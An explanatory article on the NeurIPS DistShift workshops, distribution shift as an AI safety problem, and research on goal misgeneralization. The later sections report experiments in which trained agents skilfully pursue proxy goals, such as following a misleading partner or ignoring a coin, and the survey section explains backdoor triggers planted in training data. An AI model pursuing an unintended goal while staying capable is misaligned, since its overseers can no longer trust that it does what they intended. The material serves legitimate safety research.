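# The NeurIPS DistShift workshops and distributional shift as an AI safety problem

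## Distribution shift and what the DistShift workshops covered

Distribution shift, also called distributional shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution. A model can perform very well in-distribution and badly out-of-distribution, and a developer who tests it only on in-distribution data will not find this out until the model is in use.

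The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main yearly meetings in machine learning, hosted a workshop on distribution shift, called DistShift, from 2021 to 2023. Its organisers were mostly concerned with models that lose accuracy, such as a diagnostic tool that fails on patients from another hospital. AI safety researchers also worry about distribution shift, but part of their concern is that a system could stay fully capable on new data and pursue a goal its designers never intended. Progress on the first problem is not necessarily progress on the second, even though both groups use the same vocabulary.

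### A tumour detector at a new hospital

A standard test for the hospital case comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small image patches from lymph-node slides, collected at five hospitals. The task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour tissue.

Koh and colleagues trained a network on patches from some of the hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital not included in training. About half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score around 50%, and the model's advantage over guessing fell by more than half at the new hospital. Accuracy there also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

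The likely cause is that hospitals stain their slides differently. Earlier research suggests that staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals in this sort of data. The stain doesn't change whether the tissue contains a tumour, so this is close to what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right output for each input does not.

The 22.9-point gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder, in which case a model trained there would also score below 93.2%. Koh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data, but their headline figure for Camelyon17 uses an easier comparison, between scores on the new hospital and scores on the training hospitals. On several other WILDS datasets, they did mix data from the test domains into training. The resulting models did well on both the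 original training domains and the test domains, so intrinsic difficulty is a poor explanation for the drops on those datasets. The team also picked datasets because they showed large drops, so WILDS is good evidence that shifts can do serious damage but not evidence of how often they do. The team lists other real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations.

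Models trained in the ordinary way still do worse at hospitals they haven't seen. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the WILDS baseline, which scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals but only 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at another. More specialised designs do better. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (Siddique, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model that measures how strongly the tissue absorbs light and rescales part of its response using each image's statistics. It scored 86.8% at the WILDS test hospital, compared with 67.6% for an ordinary convolutional network with about a thousand times as many parameters.

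The improvement is large but tentative. The test hospital contributes only nine patients. The team compared four versions of its own model with one version of each competing model, departed from the official WILDS protocol, and had already worked with the public test data in earlier projects. The rescaling looks like a plausible cause of the improvement, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

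### The three editions

Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, this benchmark's two lead authors, helped organise all three editions of the workshop, as did Fanny Yang and Hongseok Namkoong. The names below come from the call for papers by NeurIPS (2021), NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* page for 2022, and its 2023 counterpart.

| Date and place | Subtitle | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2021, online | Connecting Methods and Applications | Sarah Bird, Jiashi Feng, Pang Wei Koh, Sergey Levine, Percy Liang, Hongseok Namkoong, Kate Saenko, Shiori Sagawa, Fanny Yang |
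| 3 December 2022, New Orleans | Connecting Methods and Applications | Jacob Eisenstein, Chelsea Finn, Pang Wei Koh, Yoonho Lee, Hongseok Namkoong, Jonas Peters, Rebecca Roelofs, Shiori Sagawa, Masashi Sugiyama, Fanny Yang |
| 15 December 2023, New Orleans | New Frontiers with Foundation Models | Jacob Eisenstein, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Pang Wei Koh, Yoonho Lee, Hongseok Namkoong, Rebecca Roelofs, Shiori Sagawa, Masashi Sugiyama, Fanny Yang |

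The organisers of the 2021 workshop, *Connecting Methods and Applications*, wrote on its site that they aimed to bring experts in particular fields together with researchers who develop methods. They named biomedicine, wildlife conservation, sustainable development, robotics, education and criminal justice as areas where shifts had already hurt performance. They especially wanted applications that machine learning researchers rarely discuss, and said that a paper could describe a shift without proposing a new algorithm to handle it. The 2022 edition kept this text almost word for word.

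Both calls mention three settings by name: domain generalization, domain adaptation and subpopulation shift. The notation of Koh and colleagues makes the differences fairly easy to see. They treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be a hospital, a camera or a country:

P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of data within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the training set. The test distribution is another mixture with different shares.

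- **Domain generalization:** the test domains have a share of zero in training. The tumour detector is a case of this. So is a WILDS task in which a model identifies 182 animal species from camera-trap photographs: on a scale to 100 that gives rare species the same weight as common ones, its score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the photographs came from new cameras.
- **Subpopulation shift:** every test domain already occurs in training, but in other proportions. Researchers then usually report the worst-served group and not the average. A WILDS model that detects toxic comments scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst.
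- **Domain adaptation:** the developer has some data from the new domain, often without labels, and uses them to adjust the model. The later version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to the WILDS home page, added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets.

The organisers listed a wide range of remedies, including uncertainty estimation (getting a model to indicate when it is likely to be wrong), causal inference and the active collection of new data. They also asked for tests that go beyond fixed training and test sets, such as continually changing data streams or feedback loops in which a model's outputs alter the data it later receives.

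Existing methods had done poorly on WILDS, which was a reason to ask for new ones. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples, with three alternatives. CORAL pushes the model's internal features to have the same means and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features for which the best classifier differs between domains. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, minimises the error on whichever domain is currently worst. At the unseen hospital these scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% respectively, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training, although results varied so much between runs that the smallest of those differences means little. Group DRO clearly succeeded on toxic comments, where it raised the worst group's score from 56.0% to 70.0%. The neglected group was present in that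 training data, so the method could give it more weight, which it cannot do for a hospital missing from the data.

The invited talks in 2022 covered the theory of domain adaptation, extrapolation in Earth-system science, the mapping of urban trees, and speech recognition errors across different groups of speakers, according to the schedule (NeurIPS, 2022). Erin Hartman, a political scientist, spoke on external validity, which is whether an experimental result holds for people and places outside the experiment. Social scientists were studying this question long before researchers trained neural networks on hospital slides.

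### The turn to foundation models

By 2023, developers usually built new applications by adapting a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, instead of training one from scratch. The 2023 workshop focused on how this affects distribution shift. According to its call on the NeurIPS site (2023), fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several WILDS datasets, but substantial gaps remained between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance.

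The organisers asked where foundation models' added robustness comes from, and whether larger models do worse on some shifts. They also noted that fine-tuning a foundation model on a specialised dataset can remove some of the robustness that made it attractive. Finally, they asked what a shift means for a model that generates text or images, where the problem may be a type of prompt that was rare in training.

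Later work on pathology suggests that the adaptation question was a good one. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, took eight pretrained image models, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and moved the classifiers between datasets, including all twenty ordered pairs of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. Koyun measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Across the hospitals, more labelled data from the old site generally improved calibration at the new one. But when the classifiers moved between two pathology tasks that also define the positive class differently, more training data often made calibration worse. In one such pair, the calibration error of four large models rose from roughly 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 as the share of available training labels used increased from 1% to 100%.

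The three calls come closest to AI safety in 2023, when the organisers described methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback as "attempts to address the pretraining-to-downstream shift in a generative setting". Developers commonly use this method to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model further towards answers that the second model scores highly. On this view, human feedback helps to close the gap between the internet text a language model has learned from and what its users want, which is something that follows instructions and does no harm.

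This overlaps with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because the same method is one of its main tools. But the call describes the problem as a mismatch between two bodies of data. It does not address whether the finished system pursues the intended goal, or would keep pursuing it in situations the feedback never covered.

### Safety in the programme

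The titles of the accepted papers give a rough idea of how much the workshops dealt with safety in this sense. The 2022 workshop accepted 96 papers, according to its site (NeurIPS, 2022), and the conference schedule lists their titles. None contains the word "safety", "alignment", "goal" or "reward". Two mention reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Researchers used reinforcement learning for the first experiments on goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. By comparison, three papers are about financial markets, five titles contain "domain generalization", five contain "continual learning", and three contain "federated learning", which means training across many devices or institutions that don't share their data.

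Searching titles is a rough measure that can mislead in both directions. The search misses "An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation", which is about steering what a language model writes and could well matter for safety. A match for "alignment" would have proved little, because in this field the word often refers to matching the features of two domains (the "AL" in CORAL stands for it). Still, if unintended goals had been a major theme of the workshop, at least one of the 96 titles would probably have contained one of the four words.

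The schedules for the other two years suggest the same pattern, though the evidence is much thinner. The four papers named on the 2021 site cover diabetic eye disease detection, shifts in graph data, experiments with adaptive treatment assignment, and importance weighting. The six spotlight talks of 2023 include two on the image-and-text model CLIP and one on language models that keep legally risky text in a separate datastore. None of these ten titles contains any of the four words. But ten papers chosen for talks are a poor sample, and at least one 2023 workshop paper did study reward models, which predict people's preferences and are used in training from human feedback.

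Some people have links to both the workshops and AI safety research. David Krueger, a co-author of those first goal misgeneralization experiments, reviewed papers for the 2021 workshop and co-authored two posters at the 2022 one. One of them, among the two posters on reinforcement learning, applied domain generalization to agents that learn from recorded data. The other examined mode connectivity, the existence of low-error paths between separately trained networks. Chelsea Finn, a robotics and machine learning researcher at Stanford and a co-author of WILDS, spoke at the 2021 workshop, helped to organise the 2022 one and had four posters there. Finn also appears in the acknowledgements of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that included distributional shift in its short list of safety problems.

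## Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, five years before the first DistShift workshop. They were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and wanted problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on. Distributional shift (section 7) is the last of the five they chose.

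In the paper's set-up, a developer trains a model on data from one distribution, p₀, and uses it on data from another, p*. The developer has plenty of labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or get help from a person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot that has found harsh cleaning materials useful on factory floors could do a lot of damage with them in an office. It might also try to wash the office's pets with soap, having never seen pets before. In a more serious example, an agent running a power grid overloads it because the agent wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power.

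The errors are worse because the system gives no warning of them. A doctor will look again at a scan if the model reports low confidence, but will accept a wrong diagnosis that the model reports confidently. Amodei and colleagues worry that safety checks that rely on trained models can fail silently in the same way, since they may not have been trained on this kind of data either. In nearly all their examples, the system misunderstands its situation. The example of the robot that uses factory chemicals in an office comes closest to goal misgeneralization, since the robot might clean competently, but the section treats this too as a failure to recognise what it doesn't know.

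### Importance weighting

The first remedy in the section is for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. The developer gives each training example x the weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

so that examples that are common in use but rare in training count for more. The weighted examples can then serve to estimate the model's error on p*, or to retrain it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled speech recordings. Only 1% of them are noisy, but in use half of all recordings will be. The weights are:

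- clean recordings: 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505
- noisy recordings: 0.50 / 0.01 = 50

The ten noisy recordings now carry as much weight as the 990 clean ones. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (990 × 0.505² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 40

Suppose the system gets 5% of clean recordings wrong and 40% of noisy ones. The unweighted test error would be about 5.4%, while the error in use would be 22.5%. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard error is almost 8 percentage points, and one extra mistake on a noisy recording raises the estimate by 5 points. Amodei and colleagues identify this variance as the method's main limit, since it can be very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p* are close together.

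If the developer has no noisy recordings to weight, the estimate describes only clean speech. The tumour detector at an unseen hospital has roughly the same problem.

Amodei and colleagues also point out that the covariate shift assumption is untestable. To check that the right outputs haven't changed, the developer would need labels from p*, which aren't available. They consider this a particular problem for safety because a system built on a false assumption could fail without anyone noticing.

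Another difficulty is that large networks can ignore importance weights even when the weights are correct. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, a paper at that year's workshop about models that fit every training example perfectly. Developers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks exponentially as the model classifies an example more securely. When a linear classifier is trained with this loss on separable data, its boundary moves towards the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 50 is like including 50 copies of it, which doesn't change where that boundary lies.

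Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the distance, and proved that the final boundary then does depend on the weights. They also analysed a simplified problem in which one class is rarer in training but both are equally common in testing. There the usual boundary has an error of at least 1/8, while their version's error falls towards zero as the sample grows. The result requires weights much larger than the textbook ones. If one class is ten times rarer, its examples get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In experiments with neural networks on two image datasets, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

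The weights can be made to work in large networks, and earlier research had found that regularization, which discourages extreme parameter values, also helps. But the developer still needs some examples of whatever becomes common later.

### Weaker assumptions and missing labels

Another group of methods assumes less about the data. Amodei and colleagues call these partially specified models, and illustrate them with linear regression:

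y = w*·x + v, where v averages zero for every x

This leaves the shape of the noise v open but is still enough to recover w*, which minimises the squared error even if the distribution of x changes. Economists have built a large family of tools on this idea, including instrumental variables. However, the assumed part has to hold everywhere. If a relationship is linear within the training data but not outside it, the model will make wrong predictions outside that data, where the developer needs help.

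The workshop papers on invariant representations rely on a similar idea, which is to find features whose relationship to the output stays fixed while other things change. The 2022 NeurIPS schedule lists a spotlight talk by Kang Du and Yu Xiang on learning such representations when the output itself is subject to interventions.

A more modest aim is to estimate a model's error rate on p* from unlabelled data, without trying to improve the model. Amodei and colleagues call this unsupervised risk estimation. They like it because it could work even under very large shifts. If accurate predictions are hopeless, the method only has to report a high error rate.

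It may seem impossible to measure errors without knowing any right answers, but assumptions about how errors are related can make up for the missing labels. Take three classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If classifier i is right with probability aᵢ, then two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(i and j agree) = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

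The agreement rates between each pair of three classifiers give three equations for their three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, and each classifier does better than chance, each one is right 90% of the time. This assumes that the classifiers make errors independently. Three networks trained on the same data may all misclassify the same unfamiliar input in the same way, which would make them seem more accurate than they are.

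Two posters at the 2022 workshop addressed this problem. In *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022), Hui Xu and Robert Tibshirani assumed that the developer has the new inputs but not their labels. Cross-validation, the standard way to estimate error, is biased in this setting because it tests the model on more of the old data. Xu and Tibshirani instead simulated outcomes from a fitted statistical model, and their estimates outperformed cross-validation in simulations and on real data. Their method still relies on the covariate shift assumption, so the objection about untestable assumptions applies to it too.

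Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan wanted to detect only the shifts that are likely to hurt a model's performance. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), they trained extra classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data and disagree with it on the new data. If the classifiers disagree much more easily on the new data than on unseen data from the original distribution, the training data don't determine the answers on the new data, and the developer has a reason to distrust the model there. The test compared especially well with existing ones when only a few new examples were available.

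Both posters assess a whole batch of new data, whereas out-of-distribution detection works on single inputs and tries to flag any image that belongs to none of the categories the model has learned. *OpenOOD v1.5*, which appeared at the 2023 workshop, benchmarks nearly 40 such methods on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. No method performed best on every dataset. Most did poorly in a harder "full-spectrum" setting, where a detector should accept a familiar object in an unfamiliar style and still flag an unfamiliar object. This setting is probably more realistic, because users would soon ignore a detector that flagged every change of lighting or camera.

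Finally, a developer can train a model on many distributions and hope that it copes with a new one, an approach the workshops called domain generalization. Amodei and colleagues report that this had helped in speech recognition, and add that developers should stress-test such a model on data substantially different from all its training sets. The WILDS results justify this caution, since methods designed to use data from several hospitals did no better than ordinary training when tested at a new hospital.

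### Acting on a warning

Amodei and colleagues consider asking a human the natural response when a system detects a situation it cannot handle. But it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and there may be no time to ask in an emergency. For emergencies, they point to methods for conservative behaviour, such as reachability analysis, which keeps a system in states from which it can always return to safety. They knew of no work that had combined these methods with the detection of out-of-distribution failures.

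An agent that can move and act can also walk closer to a speaker it can't hear, try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise on accented speech before it needs to understand any. Amodei and colleagues thought reinforcement learning researchers had hardly begun to explore these strategies.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to this among the papers named on the 2021 workshop's site. In its test, a model diagnoses eye disease from a photograph of the retina and estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the diagnosis stands. Otherwise, a medical expert reviews the case.

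The benchmark includes two shifts. In one, models train on 35,126 images from an American screening dataset and are tested on 2,929 from India, taken from a different patient population with different equipment. In the other, models train only on eyes with at most moderate disease and are tested on 3,524 severe cases. Band and colleagues send the most uncertain share of images to an expert, score the model on the rest, and repeat this for every possible share. If a model's uncertainty is informative, its score should rise as more images go to the expert.

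This is a counterpart to asking a human, but in an easier setting. The question is always the same, an expert is always available, and the photograph doesn't change during the wait. The agent running the power grid has none of these advantages, and even doing nothing has consequences there.

The 2022 programme is similar. At least nine of its titles concern detecting shifts or anomalies, measuring uncertainty or estimating performance. None mentions an agent that asks for help or falls back on a safe action. The closest are about improving the model, for example by choosing which new examples people should label or by adapting the model to the data it encounters in use. Titles are only a rough guide, but of the topics in section 7, the workshops seem to have covered what an agent should do after detection the least.

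### Does robustness research reduce the larger risks?

Researchers who care about AI safety disagree about how valuable this work is. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four main research areas, alongside monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, also co-wrote "Concrete Problems". The 2021 paper separates the two demands made in 2016, putting withstanding unusual events under robustness, and anomaly detection and calibrated confidence under monitoring.

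Hendrycks and colleagues focus on rare and extreme events. A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs that are tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and to each other, and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. The paper argues that companies have reasons to make their systems partly robust, but much weaker reasons to prepare for events nobody has experienced. It also calls for research on "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that can book flights books one to the wrong city.

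The paper deliberately doesn't argue much from human extinction. In a later Effective Altruism Forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that it was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post revisits many of the same research areas with that risk in mind.

A year before the paper, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had taken a much less favourable view in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch rated ten research areas by how much they help to prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness got 1 out of 10, the joint lowest score, while interpretability and accountability each got 8. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, but argues that progress on robustness would mostly help companies to deploy more AI sooner, and that researchers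 in the area rarely think hard about society and human values, so they may not see the consequences of what they are helping to build.

Critch also expected the area to attract plenty of attention anyway, because companies need robust systems to have something they can sell. On a scale where 10 means most neglected, he rated it 5 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and forecast 1 for 2030. Three years of strong responses to calls for papers at NeurIPS would fit this forecast, though they wouldn't show how much progress had been made.

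Paul Christiano, another co-author of "Concrete Problems", objected in the comments. He read Critch as assuming that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its reliability and speed add up to 10 points. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release the product at a speed of 3 instead of 5, and the public gets a more reliable product.

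Critch confirmed the assumption and argued that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that it can be treated as roughly the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on how companies decide. Christiano's model seems closer to how most products reach the market, but Critch's conclusion requires only that reliability is usually what holds a release back.

They also disagreed about what the field is for. Critch gave it a better score, 4 out of 10, for what it can teach a researcher. Suppose AI systems carry out a million operations, any of which could cause a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each. Critch asked how anyone could know that if the operation has only been safe the first thousand times and the world keeps changing. Christiano answered that this is basically the goal of robustness research,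 which tries to make sure that a property tested in training will still hold later. If so, the low score is hard to explain, unless one thinks the field is making no progress on the question or the harder part lies elsewhere.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, defended robustness research by Critch's own standard. Critch wanted researchers to show that AI systems can meet demands that governments and the public are likely to make. Shah replied that most such demands will ask for some property, such as fairness, and that developers will then need a way to train a system towards that property and robustness methods to ensure it keeps that property in all situations. Shah thought this might work within a decade for a rule that chatbots should almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

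The positions are easier to reconcile if one separates ordinary shifts from extreme ones. A hospital will not keep paying for a tumour detector that fails on the hospital's slides, so developers have a financial incentive to work on that problem, much as Critch expected. The incentive is weaker for the extreme events that Hendrycks and colleagues stress, which may never happen during a product's lifetime. Most of the workshop papers described here study ordinary shifts.

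### A survey that connects the two fields

More recently, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tried to match particular kinds of shift with particular safety problems, using formal definitions. It covers four areas of safety: security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", meaning wider access to AI research.

Some of the matches are close. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small mark on images that all carry the same label, so that the model later gives that label whenever the mark appears. The mark works like any other misleading feature that matches the right answer only in training, so Liu and colleagues suggest that defences against one could work against the other. For fairness, they note that a model trained mostly on one group tends to make more errors on the rest, and that methods such as Group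 DRO narrow the gap. They connect trustworthiness partly to the ability to express uncertainty about a category that was missing from training. The link to democracy is looser. Choosing a small set of training data to represent a large one is mathematically similar to correcting for a biased sample, and it makes research cheaper.

The survey covers goal misgeneralization only briefly, in a subsection on alignment. Liu and colleagues describe it as a form of misalignment that researchers attribute to distribution shift. They then formally link it to inner alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the objective it was trained on. Their example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but has learned to rely on the background. They equate predicting from the whole image with the intended objective, and predicting from the background with the objective the model has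 learned. These objectives diverge when waterbirds appear on land.

The comparison is useful because both problems can start from a feature that was a good guide only in training. But under the definition, almost any classifier that relies on a misleading background counts as an alignment failure. The definition doesn't distinguish a model that has only become less accurate, such as one that mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, from a system that remains skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues infer from the comparison that methods against misleading correlations can also improve inner alignment. For prediction tasks, this follows almost directly from their definitions. For agents and language models, they cite a small but growing body of work and leave most of the work of transferring these methods to future research.

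## Goal misgeneralization and the methods tried against it

A wrong goal is easier to distinguish from a lack of skill in a system that acts, and the first experiments used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well.

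The agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. If it had got stuck or run into enemies, that would have been capability misgeneralization.

### How a wrong goal gets through training

Nobody rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the end of a level. The explanation that Langosco and colleagues give has four steps:

1. Training is varied enough to teach robust skills. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, so the agent can't memorise a sequence of moves and has to learn to jump and dodge in general.
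2. Some proxy goes along with the intended goal during training. Here, going right always leads to the coin.
3. The proxy is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or because progress towards it is more frequent. Evolution selects for descendants, for example, but people tend to care more about food and love.
4. The proxy and the intended goal come apart in use.

Almost every real task needs varied training, and proxies are common in complex environments. Langosco and colleagues therefore think that whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some solutions before others.

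Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer an example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice's choices. It looks for weights that reproduce those choices when it scores each flight as

score = w₁ · cost + w₂ · stops + w₃ · night

Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to find the weights 1, −5 and 2. In one training example, the two sets of weights give these scores:

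| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both put the same flight first, and they agree on the other training example too. But when several non-stop flights are on offer, the assistant will choose an expensive night flight that Alice would hate. This is an example of underspecification, in which several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data. A thousand more examples would not help if each contained only one non-stop flight.

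A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalizes this. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, but in some other situation any behaviour that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. A training method that could return any capable agent that performs perfectly in training could then return one that pursues the second goal. The lemma does not show that this outcome is likely.

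### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system could be an "agent" whose actions serve some reward function, or a "device" that follows a fixed rule without a goal. It has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment, but the agent explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the device explanation does.

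They tested this in a small grid. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on showing that a plausible proxy explained the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization broadly enough to cover classifiers and language models as well as reinforcement learning agents. A system meets their definition if, in the new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count a system as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to perform well, for instance with a little extra training. The definition doesn't assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

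The capability condition is the more important difference. Suppose the CoinRun agent runs past the coin because its network cannot recognise a coin anywhere except beside the end wall. It still acts in a goal-directed way and gets little reward, so it meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Whether it meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly more training would teach it to recognise the coin. They set no threshold for "quickly" and call their account of capability provisional.

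### Mazes, keys and a misleading partner

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When keys outnumbered chests two to one in testing, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

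In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line lay on the way), so it followed colour over shape. Neither choice is obviously mistaken, because the training reward fits both "reach yellow things" and "reach lines".

More recent work suggests that agents don't generally prefer colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence their choices more than colour did. Some shapes and colours had much more influence than others, so a single pair of objects, like the gem and the line, is weak evidence for a general preference.

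Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were coherent. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because agents trained without a distractor object had only seen one object at a time. When agents were trained on one goal and then another, values from the first stage persisted after the second. A developer who examines only the last stage of training could therefore miss the source of a wrong goal.

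Shah and colleagues at DeepMind studied goal misgeneralization in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. In training, a partner often showed it the right order, and it learned to copy the partner. When the team swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it lost reward for every wrong sphere and could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

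When the team instead flipped the same agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This capability misgeneralization did much less damage. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, while skilfully following the wrong partner led to a large negative score.

Shah and colleagues came across this failure in an existing agent, but they designed many of their other examples to produce a failure. They acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

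### What a test of accuracy can miss

CoinRun looks like covariate shift because the coin's position changes but the right action for any given screen, which is to go to the coin, does not. However, training contains no screens on which going right and going to the coin require different actions. Importance weighting can't fix this because there are no such examples to weight.

The score can also fail to show what has gone wrong. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random placement. A simple policy that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was mostly bumping into coins on its way to the end. Without that comparison, the agent's score could be mistaken for that of a clumsy agent pursuing the coin, and a tester would only think to make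 the comparison after suspecting that the agent was following the proxy.

The agent's own estimates would not necessarily give a warning either. The agent in the original experiment had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that the end of the level raised them considerably, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A monitor for falling estimates would have detected nothing unusual as the agent ran past the coin.

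The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the team made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got there. So it can be unclear which single goal a system has learned, even in a game this simple.

### When better skills make things worse

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that methods that usually improve generalization can be "ineffective or harmful" when an agent has learned the wrong goal. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(next state | state, action), predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model scores the predicted results. Improving the transition model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically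 biased, the same improvement makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

The DeepMind agent illustrates the worry. When its view was flipped upside down, it was too confused to follow anyone. A method that made it robust to flipped images would restore its ability to navigate, but it would then follow a misleading partner and lose more reward than before.

The argument depends on the improvement affecting the agent's model of the world but not its goal. This is easy to imagine if the agent has a separate model for each, but many agents are a single network in which the two may be entangled. Ngo and colleagues present the two-model agent as a source of intuitions and don't measure how often the effect occurs.

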